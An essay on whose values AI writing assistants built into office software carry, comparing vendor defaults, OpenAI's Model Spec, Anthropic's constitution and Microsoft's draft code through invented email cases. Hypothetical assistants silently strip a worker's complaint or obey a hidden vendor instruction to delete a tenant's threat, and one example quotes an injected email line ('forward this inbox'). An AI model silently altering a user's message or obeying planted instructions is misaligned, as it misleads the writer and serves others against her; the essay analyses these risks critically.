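# Whose values should AI assistants built into everyday software carry?

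## What changes when people do not choose the model they write with

An embedded assistant is an AI model built into software people use for another purpose, such as a word processor, an email program or a meeting tool. It finishes sentences, rewrites paragraphs, drafts replies and summarises documents. Microsoft, Google and Apple all ship one. Most people who write with these assistants did not pick the underlying model, and many did not pick the software either, because an employer bought it or their files and colleagues were already there. Every model is more likely to produce some phrasings, points and judgements than others because of decisions somebody made. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, have always had to ask whose values those are. The question is awkward for embedded assistants because people send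 the text under their own names but usually did not choose the model that helped write it.

### One email and four layers of control

Suppose a warehouse worker gets an email asking her to come in on Saturday. She types, "I can't do Saturday. It's the third one this month and nobody asked me about the other two." This sounds sharp when she reads it back, so she presses a button marked "Make it professional". The assistant suggests, "Thank you for reaching out. Unfortunately, I'm unavailable this Saturday, but I'd be happy to discuss other options." She sends that version. It keeps her refusal but removes her complaint and adds an offer to discuss other options, which she never meant to make.

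The case is invented, but the chain of decisions behind it is typical. It starts with the model developer, the company that trains the model in two broad stages. The model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. The developer then adjusts it with examples, ratings and written principles that reward some answers over others. This second stage probably explains much of the politeness in the suggested email. A developer can shift such tendencies simultaneously in every product that uses the model. But the developer cannot know that this manager filled two earlier Saturdays without asking, and it does not write the label on the button.

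The software vendor chooses which model to use and shapes what the model receives. When a worker presses a button to rewrite her draft, the program adds hidden instructions, which engineers call a system prompt, about the product, the task and the tone to aim for. It may also attach earlier messages from the thread and run filters over both the request and the result. The wording of the button matters too. "Make it professional" implies that the draft was unprofessional, and a button marked "Make it clearer" might have produced a different sentence from the same model. A vendor usually cannot retrain another company's model, and its instructions can only partly override tendencies the model learned in training. Google avoids this limit because it both trains its Gemini models and sells the office software that uses them.

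The customer organisation, meaning the employer, school or agency that buys the software, makes the next set of choices. Its administrators decide whether the assistant runs, for whom, on which files and with which suppliers' models. In Microsoft's office suite, only a global administrator, a high-level role, can turn the models of Anthropic, an outside developer, on or off for an organisation. Some products also let an organisation add a style guide or standing instructions, but an administrator's main controls are coarse. They govern who can use the assistant and which suppliers' models it runs on, and none of them can be set to keep a complaint in a draft.

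The writer can reject the suggestion, edit it, or ask for another that mentions the other two Saturdays. That control is real, and the case for treating the assistant as a mere tool rests on it. But she works from the sentence on her screen. She cannot read the hidden instructions, compare the suggestion with what another model would have written, or switch on a supplier that her employer has switched off. Sometimes she can choose the model. Microsoft lets people who edit Word documents with its assistant, Copilot, select models from Anthropic as well as OpenAI. But few people seem to make such choices. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that 90% of Copilot queries in the quarter to September 2026 used an automatic mode, which selects a model for each task based on quality, speed and cost.

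In office email, "values" means which points a draft raises, which tone counts as professional, what a summary leaves out and which requests the assistant refuses. Suppose the manager later asks for a summary of the week's messages. The assistant could accurately report either that one employee is unavailable on Saturday or that she objects to losing her weekends without being asked. If the worker had asked for a letter threatening to call the labour inspectorate, the assistant might have written it, softened it or declined. Each of these outcomes puts one thing ahead of another, such as harmony ahead of candour or brevity ahead of grievance, whether or not anyone at the four layers thought about Saturday shifts.

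If an assistant softens emails wherever employees complain to managers, it has a slant, meaning a systematic lean toward one opinion, tone or culture. A single softened email is not enough to show this. *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, sorts such leanings by origin. Some come from attitudes that existed before the system, some from technical constraints, and some emerge only when people use a system in a setting its designers did not have in mind. The worker's email could involve all three: workplace manners in the training text, a length limit in the hidden instructions, and one country's idea of office courtesy applied in another. Friedman and Nissenbaum used "bias" only for systems that discriminate systematically and unfairly against some people. Slant is broader, since a lean in tone may be unfair to nobody and still change what people say.

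### How the assistants reach people

Far more people have the software than have the full assistant. Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word, Outlook and Teams, had 470 million paid seats in October 2026 (Redmond, 2026, *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results*). The first official count of paid Copilot seats, in January, was 15 million (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*), and by July there were 30 million, about 7% of commercial customers (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft*). These figures exclude consumer subscriptions and people who use the more basic Copilot Chat without a paid licence, so they understate how many writers have access to some assistant. Microsoft gave no new user total in October but said daily users had grown by nearly 50% in one quarter.

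In January 2025, Google added its Gemini assistant to the standard business plans of Workspace, its office suite, and raised the price, so customers no longer bought the assistant separately. Administrators can restrict it. Apple builds its Writing Tools into the operating system, where they work in almost any text field. That same month, it began turning on Apple Intelligence, the package that includes Writing Tools, by default on compatible devices. The device's owner controls this setting unless an employer manages the device.

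A default is whatever happens if the user changes nothing, and in 2026 vendors switched several defaults back and forth. In September 2025, Microsoft told administrators that it would automatically install the Copilot app on Windows computers that already had its desktop office programs, unless they opted out (Microsoft, 2025). Neowin's *Microsoft hits pause on forced Microsoft 365 Copilot rollout* covered the plan's suspension on 16 March 2026 and attributed it to complaints, though Windows Central noted that Microsoft had given no reason. Automatic installation resumed about three months later, in mid-June, with no action needed from the user. Microsoft advised administrators to tell people beforehand "to avoid surprises". Customers in the European Economic Area were exempt.

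In July, Microsoft simplified the controls for turning off Copilot and two related tools, Facilitator and Recap, in its meeting program, Teams. Moore (2026), in *Microsoft makes major AI U-turn following user revolt*, presented this as a victory for users. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft Teams just made it easier to shut down Copilot*, specified that the change helped licensed meeting organisers. An employee who only attends the meeting would still have to ask for the tools to be turned off.

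An assistant that is "on by default" can also be one that people still have to install themselves. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Word* describes an add-in that puts OpenAI's assistant in a sidebar of Microsoft's word processor and is on by default from 1 October 2026. The administrator of a ChatGPT workspace can turn it off. Even when it is on, the organisation's Microsoft administrator must allow the add-in, and the writer must install it and sign in. A person who uses the add-in has therefore taken some steps to get it, unlike someone who finds the Copilot app already on a work computer.

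The supplier behind an assistant can also change, and writers have the least say in this. Copilot began on OpenAI's models. Microsoft then took on Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, as a subprocessor, a third party that handles customer data under Microsoft's own contracts. From 7 January 2026, Claude was on by default for most commercial customers but off by default in the European Union, the European Free Trade Association states and the United Kingdom. These exceptions are about to end. Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* that British organisations would have Claude enabled if their administrators had not chosen a setting by that date.

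The European change came at short notice. On 5 November, Lamanna (2026), in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary*, promised processing within Europe by the end of the year and described the setting there as off by default. Nine days later, Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) reported that Microsoft would turn the models on in Europe on 9 December unless an administrator had disabled them. According to ChangePilot's *Microsoft 365 December 2026 Updates*, Microsoft will respect a choice of all users, no users or named groups, but organisations that had chosen to allow Claude only inside the office programs will move to "all users" because Microsoft is retiring the narrower option.

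When a software company switches model suppliers, its writing suggestions come from a model that another company trained, with a different tone and different grounds for refusal. Coverage of these switches has focused on where the data goes, which is a fair concern too. Microsoft's leadership treats the ability to switch as a strength of its products. *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience* (Millward, 2026) reports that on a July earnings call Satya Nadella, the chief executive, promoted Microsoft's products as the best place to work with any variety of AI models and called the models "an input". Apple has been similarly flexible, announcing with Google in January 2026 that Gemini would underlie the next generation of Apple's own models.

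### Why being built in alters the question

In *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (1996), Susan Leigh Star and Karen Ruhleder studied a computer system for a scattered community of biologists and argued that whether something is infrastructure depends on its relation to the people who use it. Infrastructure is built into other arrangements and inherits the limits of whatever came before it. People learn it as part of joining a group and stop noticing it until it breaks. A water main, for example, is infrastructure to a cook but not to the plumber who works on it. By this test, a chatbot that someone opens in a browser to ask a question is still a product, while a rewrite button in an office's existing email program is becoming infrastructure, at least for those who use it without thinking.

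One change concerns consent. Someone who picks a chatbot knowing roughly how it behaves has given some sign of accepting its manner. The sign is weak, since few people study a developer's principles first, but anyone who dislikes the answers can try a rival within a minute. An employee who uses Outlook because her company does has given no such sign about Claude or GPT. Some employers did consent on their workers' behalf, but under the rule Constantin described, an employer can also acquire a new supplier by leaving a setting alone, which is little evidence of approval.

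Leaving is also hard, though how hard depends on what one leaves. Ignoring a suggestion takes a second. Turning off the assistant may need an administrator and can disable other things too. Microsoft warns that certain features may stop working for organisations that disable Anthropic's models. Leaving the software altogether means moving files, calendars and habits, and persuading colleagues to follow. An employee generally cannot do it at all. In many markets, providers learn that they have misjudged their customers when the customers go elsewhere. This signal is weak for embedded assistants, because a model whose manners are mildly annoying will lose few office subscriptions. The legal disputes over whether vendors may bundle assistants with office software are partly about restoring that signal.

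The influence is also hard to see. Copilot displays an indicator when Claude is in use, and Microsoft publishes a list of its AI subprocessors and notifies customers who subscribe to updates. These disclosures are useful to a compliance officer, but the warehouse worker still can't see which sentence another model would have offered her, and without that comparison it is nearly impossible for her to detect a slant. The manager who receives her email sees only a courteous employee with no apparent grievance. Friedman and Nissenbaum observed thirty years ago that because software is cheap to copy, a biased system that becomes a standard spreads its bias widely, and that the system's complexity hides the bias.

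Suppose a million writers each hold an opinion somewhere on a seven-point scale, and the tools they write with push each of them by 0.1 points, too little for anyone to notice. If the pushes are independent and equally likely to go up or down, they nearly cancel, and the average opinion typically moves by only 0.1 / √1,000,000 = 0.0001 points. If all the writers share one assistant that pushes them the same way, the average moves by the full 0.1 points, which is a thousand times as far, even though each writer's experience is the same in both cases.

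A shared shift of 0.1 points could matter in a close vote. If opinions follow a bell curve centred on the middle of the scale, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the shift moves about 27,000 of the million people from one side of the midpoint to the other. Competition between assistants would reduce the shift but not remove it. With four assistants of equal market share, each leaning 0.1 points in an independent direction, the typical average shift is 0.1 divided by the square root of four, or 0.05 points. This is half the effect of a monopoly and 500 times the effect of a million independent pushes. Assistants whose developers train on similar text and reward similar answers will not lean independently, so competition between them would reduce the shift by less.

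The figure of 0.1 was chosen only to illustrate the arithmetic. The example also assumes that pushes simply add up, but people argue with one another, read other things and sometimes react against a push. Some shared pushes do little harm, such as a spelling checker moving everyone from "seperate" to "separate". Still, the example shows why testing an assistant on one writer at a time can miss the effect that matters most. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan similarly showed mathematically that when competing firms all use the same algorithm to rank job applicants, the overall quality of hiring can fall even though the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own judgement. Their proof does not extend to writing, but it is still a warning that a tool can be the better choice for each user and leave the group worse off because everyone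 uses it.

### The objection that it is only a tool

A sceptic can accept every fact above and still see no problem. Nobody forces the warehouse worker to press the button or accept what it produces. Word has offered templates and synonyms for decades, and nobody asked whose values they carried. Adults can judge a sentence before they sign it, and those who dislike the assistant can ignore it or get it turned off.

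The history of Clippy lends this view some support. Clippy, an animated paperclip, was the default helper in Microsoft's Office 97 and offered help when someone began a letter. Office Watch's *Clippy at 30* (2026), a hostile account that treats Copilot as a repeat of the same mistake, recalls that people could switch Clippy off only through options that many never found. Although it was the default in the world's leading office suite, users disliked it, and Microsoft turned it off by default in 2001 and removed it in 2007. The Teams controls of July 2026 suggest that complaints still have some effect.

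Clippy, however, failed by interrupting people, which everyone could see and resent. When an assistant's smooth sentence leaves out a complaint, the writer has little reason to object, and the people affected may include a manager who never learns that an assistant was involved. The automatic installation of the Copilot app also resumed after a three-month pause, which is a reason to be less confident that complaints work.

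The objection rests on two testable assumptions. The first is that people who dislike a setting will change it, and experiments on default settings measure how often they do. The second is that people who accept a suggestion keep their own opinion, and researchers have examined this by giving writers slanted assistants and then asking what they think. Spelling checkers and predictive text offer evidence on both, because people have used them in ordinary writing for much longer. If people readily change defaults and keep their views, most of the worry about embedded assistants is unfounded, and what remains is mainly a matter of good product design. If they do neither, embedded assistants are spreading somebody's values through office writing, and users are doing very little to resist them.

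When people do not choose the model they write with, it matters a great deal whose values it carries, and there are four main answers. The company that makes the model could set its values and publish them, so that outsiders can at least criticise them. The assistant could follow the customer's values, which raises the question of whether the customer is the employer who pays for it or the person who writes with it. It could carry nobody's values and take no side wherever people disagree. Or the public could decide, through law, regulation or more direct consultation.

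## The view that the model's maker should set the values and publish them

The companies that train AI models already shape most of how those models behave. On this view, they should keep that job and publish a behaviour specification, which is an account of how their models should act and why. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024 and reorganised it in October 2026. Anthropic published a long constitution for Claude in January 2026, and Microsoft followed in September with a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct.

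### The developers' case

The developers argue first that somebody has to choose the values. OpenAI argued in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that a clever enough model can often do without detailed rules in mathematics, but that intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs to make where people disagree about values. If a developer declined to choose, the model's values would depend on its training text and on what its raters happened to prefer. The assistant would still keep or drop the warehouse worker's complaint when it rewrote the message, but nobody could explain why.

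Also, only the developer can correct a model's bad habit, such as dropping complaints from rewritten emails, in every product at once. Otherwise, each vendor would have to notice the problem before fixing it.

Once the values are published, critics can hold the company to them. OpenAI says a public target helps people tell whether an odd behaviour is intended or a mistake. In one of its examples, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company, and a reply that first makes the user justify the business ethically counts as a violation. Anyone who gets such a reply can point to the company's own text. In March 2026 OpenAI also released a set of test scenarios covering as many of the Spec's statements as possible, along with its models' scores.

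Publishing a model's rules lets outsiders scrutinise changes to them, and some do. In November the writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions of OpenAI's Model Spec line by line. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that OpenAI had moved the control of side effects from the rules that nobody can override to those that a user can. He also objected that the company had classed "love humanity" as style guidance and removed it.

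The last argument for this view is that a vendor answers to the organisations that pay it, but the text its assistant writes can harm people who are not customers, such as the recipient. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) therefore includes commitments that apply to every use of its models, including bans on mass surveillance and on targeted or large-scale manipulation. An assistant in a word processor should refuse to write thousands of individually tailored threats for a debt collector, just as a chatbot should.

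The developers present this as restraint. OpenAI says its goal is to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. If models obeyed only the instructions that OpenAI thought good for society, the company would be judging morality on a very broad scale. It prefers a few fixed limits and many defaults that other people can change.

### How a behaviour specification works

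The core of the Model Spec is a ranking of instructions, which OpenAI calls the chain of command. The 2025 version set out five levels of authority, and Mowshowitz found the ranking essentially unchanged in October 2026. "Root" rules are at the top, and nobody can override them, not even OpenAI through its own hidden messages. "System" rules come next, and only OpenAI can vary them. The instructions of the software vendor, whom OpenAI calls the "developer", rank third, and the user's rank fourth. "Guidelines" are at the bottom, and even hints in the context can override them.

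To answer a request, the model should gather every instruction that might apply and discard any that conflicts with a higher-ranked one. If a vendor's hidden prompt limits rewrites to 80 words and the writer asks the assistant to keep every detail of a long letter, the assistant should keep to the limit, because the vendor's instruction ranks higher. When two instructions at the same level conflict, the model should follow the later one. Quoted material has no authority. If an incoming email contains the sentence "forward this inbox to the following address", an assistant summarising the email should report the sentence rather than obey it.

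Default tone and format are guidelines, so a chatty draft can make the reply chattier without anyone asking. Truthfulness and objectivity are firmer defaults that only an explicit instruction can change. If a tenant's letters plainly favour rent control, the assistant should still give an even answer to her factual question about it, unless she asks for the case in favour. The 2026 revision keeps this rule. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model may take a particular perspective on request but should not infer that preference from what it thinks people want to hear.

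The same revision groups the guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also drops most of the detailed style rules, on the grounds that style should follow what people prefer. That is sensible in a long conversation, where people reveal their preferences, but a model behind a rewrite button has much less evidence of what the user prefers.

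A specification is a target for training, and OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. The company usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of its models' current behaviour.

### How the three documents differ

Anthropic's constitution covers much of the same ground differently. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as an attempt to form character and virtue. The constitution absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties. For everything else, Anthropic mostly explains its reasons and relies on Claude's judgement. Vendors, which Anthropic calls operators, can adjust or restrict Claude's defaults, and users can adjust them further as far as the vendor allows.

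The two companies make different promises about other firms' products. Anthropic lets a vendor restrict what Claude will do but not turn Claude against the basic interests of the person using it. OpenAI applies its red lines everywhere but makes some commitments only for its own consumer products. For example, it promises never to use hidden instructions to deliberately compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. In the 2025 text, OpenAI encouraged but did not require outside vendors and the administrators of workplace subscriptions to follow these extra principles. A person using ChatGPT therefore has an assurance that someone using the same model in another company's software may lack.

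OpenAI and Anthropic both worry about their models influencing people's opinions. OpenAI relies mainly on a default of objectivity. Anthropic asks Claude to be as reticent as a mediator or civil servant on contested political questions, and generally not to volunteer its opinions, because Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. This concern applies at least as strongly to an assistant in an office suite. Whether models are this even-handed in practice needs to be tested.

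Microsoft's draft code of conduct instead emphasizes human control. Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the draft runs to 37 pages. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for the company's future models in an interview covered by Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. A model must accept shutdown, and it must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. These priorities settle who can stop a model, but they offer less help when a model gently shifts the opinions of someone who sees no reason to stop it.

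Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is also written only for the company's own MAI models, which don't power every Microsoft product. When Copilot runs on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, another company's document guided that model's training. Microsoft had not used the draft in training when it published it, but plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

### One letter to a landlord

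Suppose a tenant asks the assistant to make this complaint more professional: "The heating has been off for three weeks and you've ignored four messages. Fix it by Friday or I'm going to the council." One possible rewrite keeps the three weeks, the four messages, the deadline and the council, but in calmer words. Another is also professional in some sense but is no longer a complaint: "I am writing to follow up on the heating and would appreciate an update at your earliest convenience."

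Under OpenAI's Spec, no fixed limit prevents the model from helping, and the objectivity default hardly matters because she has asked for help with her own letter, not for a fair account of the dispute. Faithfulness to her intent favours the rewrite that keeps her demands. Mowshowitz quotes a similar case from the October text, in which OpenAI says that a user might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this and help the user think, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user might decide as a decision already made. On that reasoning, quietly deleting her threat to go to the council would be a mistake.

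The constitution probably leads to the same letter for different reasons. Anthropic wants Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and replacing an ultimatum with a polite enquiry is too liberal a reading of "professional". Claude should also be considerate to the landlord, for instance by not inventing a failed safety inspection to strengthen the tenant's case, but without representing the landlord's interests. Microsoft's priorities allow the request but barely help to choose between the two rewrites. The tenant has control in either case, since she can reject the text.

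The documents differ in a harder case, where the landlord's management company has built the assistant into its tenant portal with a hidden instruction to leave out any mention of the council. By Anthropic's standard, this looks like turning Claude against the user, and Claude should not comply silently. Under OpenAI's ranking, the vendor's instruction outranks the tenant's, so she would need a higher rule to protect her. The ban on large-scale manipulation might protect her, but reasonable people could disagree about whether removing one sentence from every tenant's letter counts as manipulation.

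In the ordinary version, the three documents agree on more than the tenant might expect. None of their main principles calls for a weak letter, but she could still get one, for the same reasons that apply to the warehouse worker's email.

### Nobody elected the developer

An obvious objection is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have no mandate to decide how tenants address landlords. OpenAI's process is open by company standards. Any employee can propose a change, dozens have contributed text, and staff from many departments approve the result, but all of these people work for one firm. The tenant has probably never seen the document, and in Copilot she may not know which document to look for. In Copilot's automatic mode, the same button could use a model that follows OpenAI's Spec in the morning and one that follows Anthropic's constitution in the afternoon.

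The developers can reply that nobody elected the people who wrote Word's grammar rules or the manager who bought the software, and that those people seldom publish their reasons. Nor does every user need to read a specification for it to do some good. Most shoppers ignore food labels, yet labels still help them because inspectors and journalists read them. The companies invite objections too. OpenAI asked the public where they disagreed with the new balance, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, and Microsoft put its draft out for consultation. (Giving the public an actual say is a further step, with its own difficulties.)

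This reply is stronger on criticism than on remedies, since Mowshowitz can show that a rule has changed but has no power to reverse it. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI justified giving vendors broad latitude on the grounds that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users "will be less competitive in an open market". Office software is a poor example of such a market, because unhappy writers can rarely switch. OpenAI also said that users can always turn to its own consumer products for a transparent experience. For an employee, that would mean pasting work email into a separate service, which many employers forbid.

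Publication is therefore a strong reason to prefer an open developer to a secretive one, but a weaker reason to let the developer settle contested questions. The developer has the best claim to set the fixed limits, since few people would defend a customer who wants them lifted, and a much weaker claim to decide how blunt a tenant may sound.

### Whether a written value reaches a small feature

The other objection is practical: a developer can publish a commitment to human agency and still ship an autocomplete that ignores it. OpenAI concedes that training can never cover every situation, and that a model may produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently elsewhere. For example, a model may have learned in chat to disclose its edits by adding a line beneath the draft, such as "I removed the reference to the council; tell me if you want it back." That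 works well in a conversation, but a rewrite button that displays only the replacement text would drop the line, and the user would not be told about the deletion.

The most encouraging evidence that models can apply trained values in new situations comes from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues found that teaching older Claude models the reasons for good behaviour generalized better than training them on the right answers. When they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from being in the dilemma oneself. Training on documents about the constitution, and on stories of AIs behaving well, also helped. Training directly on cases resembling the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

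Seven months later, the company's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the models, sounded less hopeful. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two statements are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some kinds of training can carry over to very different situations, while Lindsey described what often happens in practice. For office writing, the December remark should probably carry more weight, since it concerns character in general and the May experiments measured serious misbehaviour. An assistant that would never blackmail anyone may still soften every complaint. But neither Lindsey nor Kutasov and colleagues tested a rewrite button, so a developer should not assume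 its principles hold in a feature until someone has tested that feature. A simple test would be to put a few hundred complaint letters through both the chat window and the button, then count how many demands and deadlines remain in each version.

### Where a chat specification runs out

OpenAI's rules fit conversation best. The 2025 Spec describes models trained on inputs in the form of conversations, and it says that a model running inside another company's application cannot know whether a separate end user exists or how its output relates to what that person sees. Under the October revision, which relies further on dialogue, the model should ask or state its assumption when something is unclear or sensitive, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*. An autocomplete suggestion, shown as grey text ahead of the cursor, has no room for a question or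 a stated assumption.

Autocomplete also makes suggestions without a request. If the tenant types "I think the rent increase is" and pauses, the assistant might offer "reasonable", "unfair" or "higher than I expected". The objectivity default requires an explicit instruction before the model takes a side, and she hasn't given one. But the sentence is hers, so the assistant has to guess her opinion from the draft to make a useful suggestion. OpenAI warns against a similar inference when a model answers questions. The assistant could avoid the problem by offering nothing after words such as "I think", though that would make it less convenient.

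Some inline features may fall outside a specification altogether. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access Claude models, but the company says it also trains specialised models that do not fully fit the document. A small model built only to complete sentences could be one.

Some of the newer guidance does carry over well to writing tools. In Cornelißen's example, a woman has told the model in an earlier conversation that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this in a draft to her colleagues. This is a concrete rule about what belongs in a document other people will read, and a vendor could test it now.

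Summaries need more rules of that kind, covering both what to include and what to leave out. When the warehouse manager asks for a summary of thirty emails, the manager is the user, so the assistant is meant to be faithful to the manager's intent. The email from the worker who objected to losing her Saturdays is only quoted text. The rule that quoted text has no authority rightly prevents her email from controlling the assistant, but it doesn't require the summary to include her objection. OpenAI's value of care, which includes attention to the people a task affects, comes closest to protecting her.

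A developer could close part of this gap with examples written for each feature. It might specify that a rewrite keeps every complaint, demand and deadline unless the writer asks otherwise, and that a summary mentions any objection addressed to its reader. If these rules were defaults, a vendor could still override them with one line in its hidden prompt. Making them fixed limits would protect the tenant and the warehouse worker, but the developer would then be imposing its own rules of office etiquette on every customer.

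## The view that the employer's or the writer's own values should govern

A rule that keeps every complaint in a rewritten email would protect the warehouse worker, but some people want their complaints taken out. A father who has typed three angry paragraphs to his daughter's school may use the assistant to cut two of them. On this view, the developer should leave such decisions to the people who use the assistant and keep only its fixed limits against serious harm.

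### Why the users might decide

The person who sends a message is responsible for it. If an email insults a client, the client blames the person who signed it, and her employer may lose the account. The company that trained the model loses nothing, so it has less reason to get the tone right for that client.

People also disagree about manners without anyone being wrong. "Send me the figures by noon" is ordinary in one office and rude in another. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, argued that training on pooled human ratings is unlikely to represent such differences, partly because few people do the rating. Projects typically used fewer than 100 raters, mostly in the United States, and in one project about 20 raters supplied 80% of the data. Developers have since added written specifications, but a single rule about bluntness would still suit some offices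 better than others.

This view also draws on the ordinary idea of what a helper is for. A secretary drafting a manager's rejection letter to a job applicant may refuse to include a lie, but the manager decides whether to hire the applicant. The manager is the principal, the person on whose behalf the secretary acts. With an embedded assistant, it is less clear whether the principal is the employer, who bought the software, or the writer, who is using it.

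### A grievance written with the employer's software

Much of what people write at work belongs to the employer. A letter to a customer goes out in the company's name and can legally bind it. A bank may need a risk warning in every letter about investments. Kirk and colleagues note that a company would run a commercial risk if it gave staff full control over a model's output and they used the model to write abusive messages. Employees usually have to follow the house style even if they dislike it, with or without AI.

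Suppose the warehouse worker writes a formal grievance about her Saturdays. Company policy promises a week's notice of weekend shifts. In Word, on her work account, she types, "The company broke its own notice policy twice this month, and I want both Saturdays paid as overtime." The company's lawyers have told the assistant never to say that the company has broken a law or a policy. They wrote that instruction for letters to customers, where a careless admission could be expensive, but the assistant applies it to everything. It suggests that she write instead, "I have some concerns about the notice period for recent weekend shifts."

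The assistant has done its job if the employer's values govern, but it has failed the writer if hers do, since the accusation was the point of her letter. Her claim is stronger here, because the employer's authority over tone comes from the text going out in its name, and a grievance goes out in the writer's name and is addressed to the employer.

Workers do use AI for such letters. Colletta (2026), in *AI-assisted employee complaints are on the rise*, reported that nearly three-quarters of European business leaders had seen an increase in AI-assisted complaints, grievances or legal claims. Among UK employers with rising disputes, one in three called AI assistance a significant cause, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI-assisted complaints fuel workplace disputes as new employment laws loom*. Both figures are impressions from the people who receive the complaints. An employment law expert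 in The Irish Times' *AI tools make it 'quicker and easier' to submit worker grievance claims* (2026) pointed to tools such as ChatGPT, which a worker can open at home. Workers may therefore find it easiest to avoid their employer's assistant when the conflict is sharpest, as in a grievance, since few people would move forty routine emails a day to another program to avoid a slightly softened tone.

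An assistant can also add more than the worker wanted. In Wales HR Network's *The Rise of AI-Generated Grievances* (2026), the employment law expert Owen John says AI-drafted grievances are often far longer than usual, full of legal terms, and too optimistic about the employee's case. The employer must still deal with them fairly, but the padding can hide the concern that needs investigating. An assistant that expands a complaint about two missed notices into nine pages of case law follows the worker's wishes no better than one that deletes her accusation.

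### How an assistant follows somebody's values

The simplest method is to put standing instructions or style rules in the hidden prompt. Specific style rules, such as "write 'customers', never 'clients'", are easy to check. An assistant can also draw on a memory of the writer's past documents so that its suggestions resemble her usual phrasing.

A more thorough method trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to an otherwise unchanged model, on one person's writing. *Small Is Enough* (2026) describes a system called InMyStyle, in which several other models each restate the writer's own paragraphs in typical machine prose. The adapter then learns to turn the machine versions back into the originals. With three helper models, 300 paragraphs would produce 900 training pairs. The writer can then feed in AI-edited text and get back something closer to her own style without asking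 for it. Her documents and the training text stay on her machine, which matters if she doesn't want her employer to hold a model of how she writes.

Such an adapter learns how she writes, which is different from what she wants to say. If an earlier edit has removed her accusation, the adapter will probably express the weaker sentence in her voice. Kirk and colleagues similarly distinguish adapting to someone's communication preferences, such as length and formality, from adapting to their values or ideology. An employer can have a house style without a view on whether its workers should complain, and software can likewise have one without being designed to encourage or discourage complaints.

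All these methods need a model that is steerable. *STEER-BENCH* (2025) defines steerability as a model's ability to adapt its output to guidance, preferences, norms or constraints from users or developers. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, treat it as one of three ways in which a model can serve people with different values:

- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents every reasonable answer to a question, where "reasonable" means that the answer has some evidence behind it or that many people would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a public finds acceptable.
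- **Steerable pluralism:** given a question and a chosen attribute, such as a value, a culture or a school of thought, the model gives an answer that faithfully reflects that attribute.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as a particular population would.

For a rewrite button, Overton pluralism would mean showing several versions, from blunt to gentle. This is helpful for an important letter but tiresome for routine emails. Distributional pluralism suits simulated surveys better than individual writers. Suppose 60% of office workers want blunt rewrites and 40% want gentle ones. An assistant that matched this distribution by offering everyone blunt text 60% of the time would satisfy 52% of requests on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while one that always offered blunt text would satisfy 60%. Only steering the assistant to each writer's preference could satisfy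 nearly everyone, and Sorensen and colleagues list writing assistance among the uses of steering. They add that somebody must still decide which attributes are acceptable, and that broad labels such as a nationality can turn into stereotypes.

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that steering worked systematically less well as goals became more specific, though it tested only one goal and one prompt at a time. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) asked models to rewrite text and found that they also changed features nobody had asked them to change. The same thing happened to the warehouse worker, who asked for a different tone and got different content.

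People may also fail to reach text that a model can write. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (2025) tested this by giving people five attempts to prompt a model towards a headline it had already produced, without using the headline's own words, and the results were poor. Current models probably follow instructions better than the older ones tested, but that doesn't help a writer who cannot describe the tone she wants.

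A long memory may not solve this either. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, asked models to choose which of two responses a particular user would prefer. The best models were right more than 99% of the time when given only the relevant preferences, but less than 75% of the time when given the user's full profile. They had trouble finding the preferences that mattered in a longer description, and an assistant with ten years of someone's email would have a very long description to search.

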